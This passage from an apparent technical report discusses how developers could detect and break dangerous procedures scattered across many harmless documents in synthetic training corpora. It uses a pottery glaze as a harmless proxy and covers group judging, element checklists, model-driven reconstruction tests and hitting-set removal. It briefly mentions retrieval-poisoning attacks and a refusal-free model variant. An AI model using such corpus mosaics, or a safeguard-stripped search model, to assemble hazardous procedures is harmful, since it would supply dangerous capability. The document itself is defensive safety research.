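In 2003, Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved how hard one narrow version of the problem is. In this version, a database has released the sums of various groups of secret values, and an auditor has to find out whether the sums determine any single value (as described in Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008, *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*).

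For example, let each value be 1 if a glaze contains an ingredient and 0 if it does not. One document states that the glaze contains exactly one of ash and bone, another that it contains exactly one of bone and chalk, and a third that it contains exactly two of the three. No single document shows whether any particular ingredient is present. Together they show that the glaze contains ash and chalk but no bone.

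This is easy with three ingredients, but Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that the general problem is coNP-complete when every value is 0 or 1. No known method solves every case of such a problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Because a corpus can contain statements like these, a developer can't expect a fast program to find every inference in every possible corpus. But the proof concerns worst cases, and a corpus that states eight settings outright is much easier to check. A deduction too hard for the screening program is probably also too hard for the student or its user, unless somebody tells them which documents to combine.

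Jonsson and Krokhin also consider partial leaks, in which the released information narrows a value to *K* possibilities or fewer. They show that, for some kinds of statement, an auditor can check quickly for one value of *K*, but checking for *K* + 1 is coNP-complete. An auditor might therefore be able to tell quickly whether a setting is fully revealed, but not whether it has been narrowed to two values, which is enough for a potter who can test several guesses.

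### Judging documents in groups

A practical search must first reduce the number of combinations. One way is to sort the corpus into groups and have a language model assess each group as a whole. For example, the developer could sort 100 million documents by subject into a million groups of 100. The model would check whether the documents in each group together would let somebody do anything dangerous that no single document would allow. If so, it would have to identify the procedure and the document that supplies each piece. An expert would then review the flagged groups.

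A group of 100 documents averaging 1,000 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once. But the groups together contain only about 5 billion pairs of documents, or one in a million of the pairs in the corpus. The method therefore depends on the sorting to put documents that fit together in the same group.

Sorting by subject would separate the parts of the recipe for Corran blue. The column on wood ash would go with gardening, the exercise on ratios with mathematics and the potter's profile with biographies. The developer could sort the corpus several times, for example once by subject and once by uncommon names. Names seem more promising, because a reader would depend on them too. The developer would still miss a fragment that never mentions the glaze, unless they followed links as Hinke did.

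A developer could also group documents that appear together unusually often in the results of many searches. This could link documents that answer related questions, even if their subjects differ. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which studies attacks on systems that fetch documents for a language model to read, surveys a defence that uses the same signal to flag documents.

However, the paper describes its tests of these defences as exploratory, and the defences were meant to catch documents planted by an attacker. Such documents may stand out because the attacker wrote them to match particular queries. Fragments that a teacher wrote by accident may look like any other text. Another method in the survey looks for rare words, but the vocabulary of computer attacks is rare only in general text and common in technical writing on security, just as the vocabulary of glaze chemistry is common in a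 pottery corpus.

Other researchers have studied how to judge a combination that someone has already assembled. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) deals with images and texts that may look harmless separately but are harmful together. One of its prompts requires the judge to name an item, a hazardous thing associated with it and the relationship between them. If the judge cannot find such a connection, it must report that it found no risk.

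This would be a good rule for judging groups of documents, because an expert could check the connection. But the same prompt labels the pair as known to be harmful, so the judge's answers cannot be used to measure how often it would flag harmless pairs. The judge also does not have to find the pairs in a large collection.

False alarms could overwhelm the experts. Suppose ten of the million groups contain a dangerous mosaic, and the judge detects nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless groups. The experts would receive about 10,000 groups, only nine of them dangerous. At half an hour per group, the review would take about 5,000 hours.

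### Checking for the elements of a known procedure

A developer who knows which procedure to look for can search much more efficiently. Experts list the procedure's essential elements, with acceptable values and common wordings for each. A program searches the corpus for each element, and a language model or a person checks the matches. A table then records how many documents supply each element, with another column for the student's other training text. For Corran blue, the table might list dozens of documents for each of seven settings and none for the drying time.

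The search itself is feasible. *SoftMatcha* (2025) describes a fast tool that finds approximate matches for a phrase in billion-scale collections of text, and suggests using it to find harmful training text. The paper warns that finding all such text is difficult because the same idea can be phrased in so many ways. This difficulty is especially important for synthetic corpora, which restate facts so often.

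Small errors in the search add up over a whole procedure. If a procedure has eight settings and the search finds each one independently 90% of the time, an alarm that required all eight would miss 57% of the corpora that contain the full recipe. An alarm that required only six would catch 96% of them, but could also flag corpora that lack two of the settings.

A list can also fail because a procedure can work in more than one way. If a potter could use bone ash in place of wood ash, someone who searched only for wood ash might wrongly conclude that the recipe was incomplete. The experts would need to list the substitutes. Because a substitute may require changes to other settings, they would also need to record which versions of the elements work together.

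Like a classification guide, a list of elements covers only procedures that somebody has thought of. It still improves on a list of suspicious terms like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, which counts terms within one document, because it can detect that eight documents each contain one necessary piece. No published study appears to have measured how well this works on a training corpus.

### Asking a model to rebuild a procedure

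A capable language model with a search tool could look for connections that experts did not list. The developer would give it a goal, such as producing a particular glaze, and ask it to assemble instructions from the corpus. A test could use a harmless proxy procedure and proceed in four steps:

1. Experts write down the correct procedure for grading, but do not show it to the model.
2. The model tries to give the procedure without access to the corpus.
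3. The model tries again with access. It searches, reads the results, decides what is missing and searches again, naming a source document for each step of its answer.
4. The experts grade both answers, remove the documents the model used and let it try once more.

The difference between the first two answers shows how much the corpus helped, and the last attempt shows whether other documents supply the same pieces. An invented procedure works best, because the model cannot have learned it already.

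This method is useful when the hard part is bringing the right documents together, as it was for Swanson with fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The model can discover from one document that it needs another on a different subject. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built is probably the closest published example, since it read training data and investigated anything suspicious. But its task was to find attacks on a model's safety training, not to rebuild a procedure from the data.

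A single failure means little because a different first query might have succeeded. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Even after 20 failures, the success rate per attempt could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model might also refuse to look for a real hazardous procedure, so the developer would need a version without refusals and would have to guard it carefully.

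A successful search can exaggerate the danger, because the right query can retrieve a setting that appears in only one document, which the student would probably never learn. Training a test model directly measures what a student learns, but the search also identifies the documents involved.

Results for a proxy may also differ from those for the real procedure, because the proxy may use more distinctive names or its elements may appear in more of the documents. The developer could choose several proxies that differ in these ways, but would still have to judge which one most resembled the hazard.

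### Which piece to remove

If a search finds a complete procedure, the developer may be able to make it unusable by removing one essential element. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, applies similar reasoning to knowledge inside a model. A cyberweapon needs several components, such as a payload and a trigger mechanism, so removing a model's knowledge of them reduces the hazard.

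For Corran blue, removing one setting works only if the potter cannot guess it. If the setting has ten plausible values, the potter can find the right one with ten test tiles. A potter with a thousand tiles would still have a one in ten chance of success if the developer removed four such settings. The developer also has to remove each setting from every document that gives it, including paraphrases.

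Several procedures may share elements, which lets the developer break more than one at once. Ashby and colleagues give an example based on work by Lin from 1989. Four sensitive collections contain these elements:

- A, B and C
- A, C and F
- D, F, Y and Z
- E, F, G and H

Protecting F and A breaks all four collections, which protecting any single element would not do. F is in every collection except the first, and A is in the first. Ashby and colleagues note that C would work as well as A, and so would B.

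For *m* procedures, let *S*ᵢ be the set of elements that procedure *i* requires. The developer wants the smallest set *H* that shares at least one element with every *S*ᵢ. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A simple method is to choose the element that breaks the most procedures, then the one that breaks the most of those left, until none remain. For 100 procedures, this method selects at most about 5.2 times the smallest possible number of elements. Standard optimisation software could probably find the smallest set for a list of that size.

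Accounting for the value of what the developer removes is harder. Suppose F is a general rule about cooling kilns that appears in 300 useful documents, while every other element appears in ten. Removing F and A would lose up to 310 documents, but removing A, D and E would also break all four procedures and lose at most 30. The developer should therefore minimise the value lost, which may mean removing more elements. DISSECT let its users assign a value to the loss from restricting each item, then used those values to select what to restrict. Su had shown in 1986 that a related problem, protecting certain data while keeping as much as possible available, is NP-complete.

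Ordinary science is hard to value, and sometimes every essential piece is ordinary science. A procedure might need only common facts about heat, drying and ratios, combined in an unusual way. Removing any of these facts would make the student worse at many harmless tasks, and would have little effect if the student had already learned the fact from the web. Database designers had the same problem, because restricting a public fact in one database could not make it secret again.

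Deleting an element can also draw attention to it. Ashby and colleagues list missing and disappearing data among the things people draw inferences from. If a pottery textbook gave the cooling rate of every glaze except one, a reader might wonder why. A student model is less likely to detect the gap, but people may also read the corpus if the developer publishes it.

A developer may be able to make a fact less precise instead. The US Census Bureau protected individuals by merging records into broader categories and adding noise to numbers before releasing data. Similarly, "cools at 65 degrees an hour" could become "cools slowly". This would preserve most of the lesson, but it would remove the hazard only if the exact number was the dangerous part. Adding noise to a textbook's numbers would be worse, because it would teach the student false facts.

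### Costs and false alarms

Minder and colleagues needed about 579 GPU-hours to score a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens with a small classifier, one document at a time. The table uses this figure and their costs for language models to estimate the cost of screening 100 million documents, or about 100 billion tokens. It assumes $2.50 per GPU-hour, the same price as for the test models, although Minder and colleagues used a different chip.

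| Task | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier scores each document | 50 | $130 |
| A 35-billion-parameter model reads each document once | 25,000 | $63,000 |
| The same model reads each document in five different groups | 127,000 | $320,000 |
| A much larger model, Kimi K2.5, reads each document once | 1.7 million | $4.2 million |
| The 35-billion-parameter model judges every pair | 1.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

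These figures are rough. The Qwen model read at most 1,920 tokens of each document and wrote a short comment on each, but a judge would read much longer inputs and write one answer per group. Minder and colleagues estimated the cost of Kimi K2.5 from a short trial and found the model too expensive for the full job. Even one pass with the 35-billion-parameter model over the 8 trillion synthetic tokens that DatologyAI generated for the Trinity models would cost about $5 million.

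Developers often save money by running a cheap classifier over everything and sending only the suspicious documents to a better judge. That wouldn't work here, because the fragments are harmless by themselves and most would never reach the judge. A cheap first step has to select documents by what connects them, such as a shared name or an element on a list.

Even the ordinary check of single documents produced many false alarms. Minder and colleagues took 975 documents that their classifier had put in its most severe category and had Claude Opus 4.6 rate them again. It agreed on only 2.7% and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and records of who owned a web address. The researchers could tolerate this because a false alarm only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless document, but a developer who deleted everything in that category would mostly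 delete harmless text.

The 2.7% figure depends on a second model's judgment, which may also be wrong, and it applies to one classifier and one kind of web text. It does not predict how well a judge of document groups would do. Judging groups is harder, though, because almost any hundred technical documents contain facts that somebody could imagine combining. If the judge had to name the combination, a second search could check whether the documents contained the pieces.

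Minder and colleagues checked only documents that scored above their threshold, so they did not measure how many harmful ones scored below it. Misses would be even harder to count in a search for mosaics, because nobody knows how many the corpus contains. The developer could estimate the detection rate by planting invented recipes, as with a test model. If the search found 15 of 20, the estimate would be 75%, but with so few recipes the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%.

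### Protecting the list and the results

For a real hazard, the list of essential elements would be dangerous for the same reason a published classification guide is. If it included acceptable values, it might amount to the procedure itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* gives a similar reason for testing proxy knowledge instead of collecting sensitive information directly.

A developer could divide the list so that each reviewer searched for one element and only a small group saw the combined results. Replacing each setting with an ordinary one-way code would offer little protection, because someone who knew that the top temperature had ten plausible values could encode all ten and see which matched.

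Dividing the list protects only the search's input. If the search succeeds, its output names the procedure and the documents that contain the pieces, and a model asked to rebuild the procedure may write it out in full. Scattered fragments are hard to use because someone has to find them and put them together, and the search does that work. The developer therefore has to restrict the results as tightly as the complete procedure. A public report could give only the number of alarms and what the developer did about them.

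### Prompt records and divided suppliers

A developer who keeps the teacher's prompts can search them along with the finished text to find documents that came from the same topic, chapter plan or source passage, even when they share no wording. If a source passage supplied a fragment, the developer can remove that fragment before the teacher restates it in dozens of documents. The Tencent pipeline produced an average of about 2.1 million tokens for each of its 15,387 topics, so a judge would have to read each topic's documents in parts.

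Prompt records also help the developer detect deliberate scattering. Eight requests from one account, each asking for an odd detail in an unrelated article, might look suspicious together. But if the teacher added a glaze setting from memory to a gardening column, the prompt would not show it, so the developer still has to search the text.

Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish offline auditing, which looks for leaks after a database has answered, from online auditing, which checks each new answer together with the earlier ones before releasing it. Searching a finished corpus is offline auditing. A developer could also audit online by keeping a tally of the listed elements and stopping the teacher before it writes the last few.

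Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed a similar tally for databases in 1994. Their system recorded which entries each user had seen, so repeated entries did not count twice. It refused further answers once the user had seen too much of a protected set. It handled only a single table and simple queries. To do the same with text, a program would first have to recognise when two differently worded sentences gave the same setting.

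A tally fails if different people hold the pieces. Ashby and colleagues note that monitoring each user's queries does not stop several users from pooling their answers. The same problem arises when a developer buys text from several suppliers, because each could screen its own text perfectly without finding the whole recipe.

*Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) gives an example with two databases. A personnel file shows that someone is a fighter pilot, and a medical file shows that the same person is four months pregnant. Anyone who joins the files can probably infer that the pilot is not flying, which neither file states. The paper proposes a cryptographic method that would stop people from linking the records in other ways.

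*Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) describes a case in which several security agencies may each hold a file on the same person but be unable to simply join their databases. Suppliers who do not want to show each other their text are in a similar position, but a blind comparison would be harder for them because two passages about a glaze do not share a record number.

Each supplier could report which listed elements its text contains, and the developer could combine the reports. But every supplier would then need at least part of the dangerous list. Searching the combined text would usually be simpler for the developer, who needs all of it to train the student anyway.

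That solution fails once the developer releases an open-weight student model and somebody else trains it further. The two developers may not have access to each other's corpus. If each corpus contains part of a procedure, neither developer can find the whole procedure by searching their own corpus.
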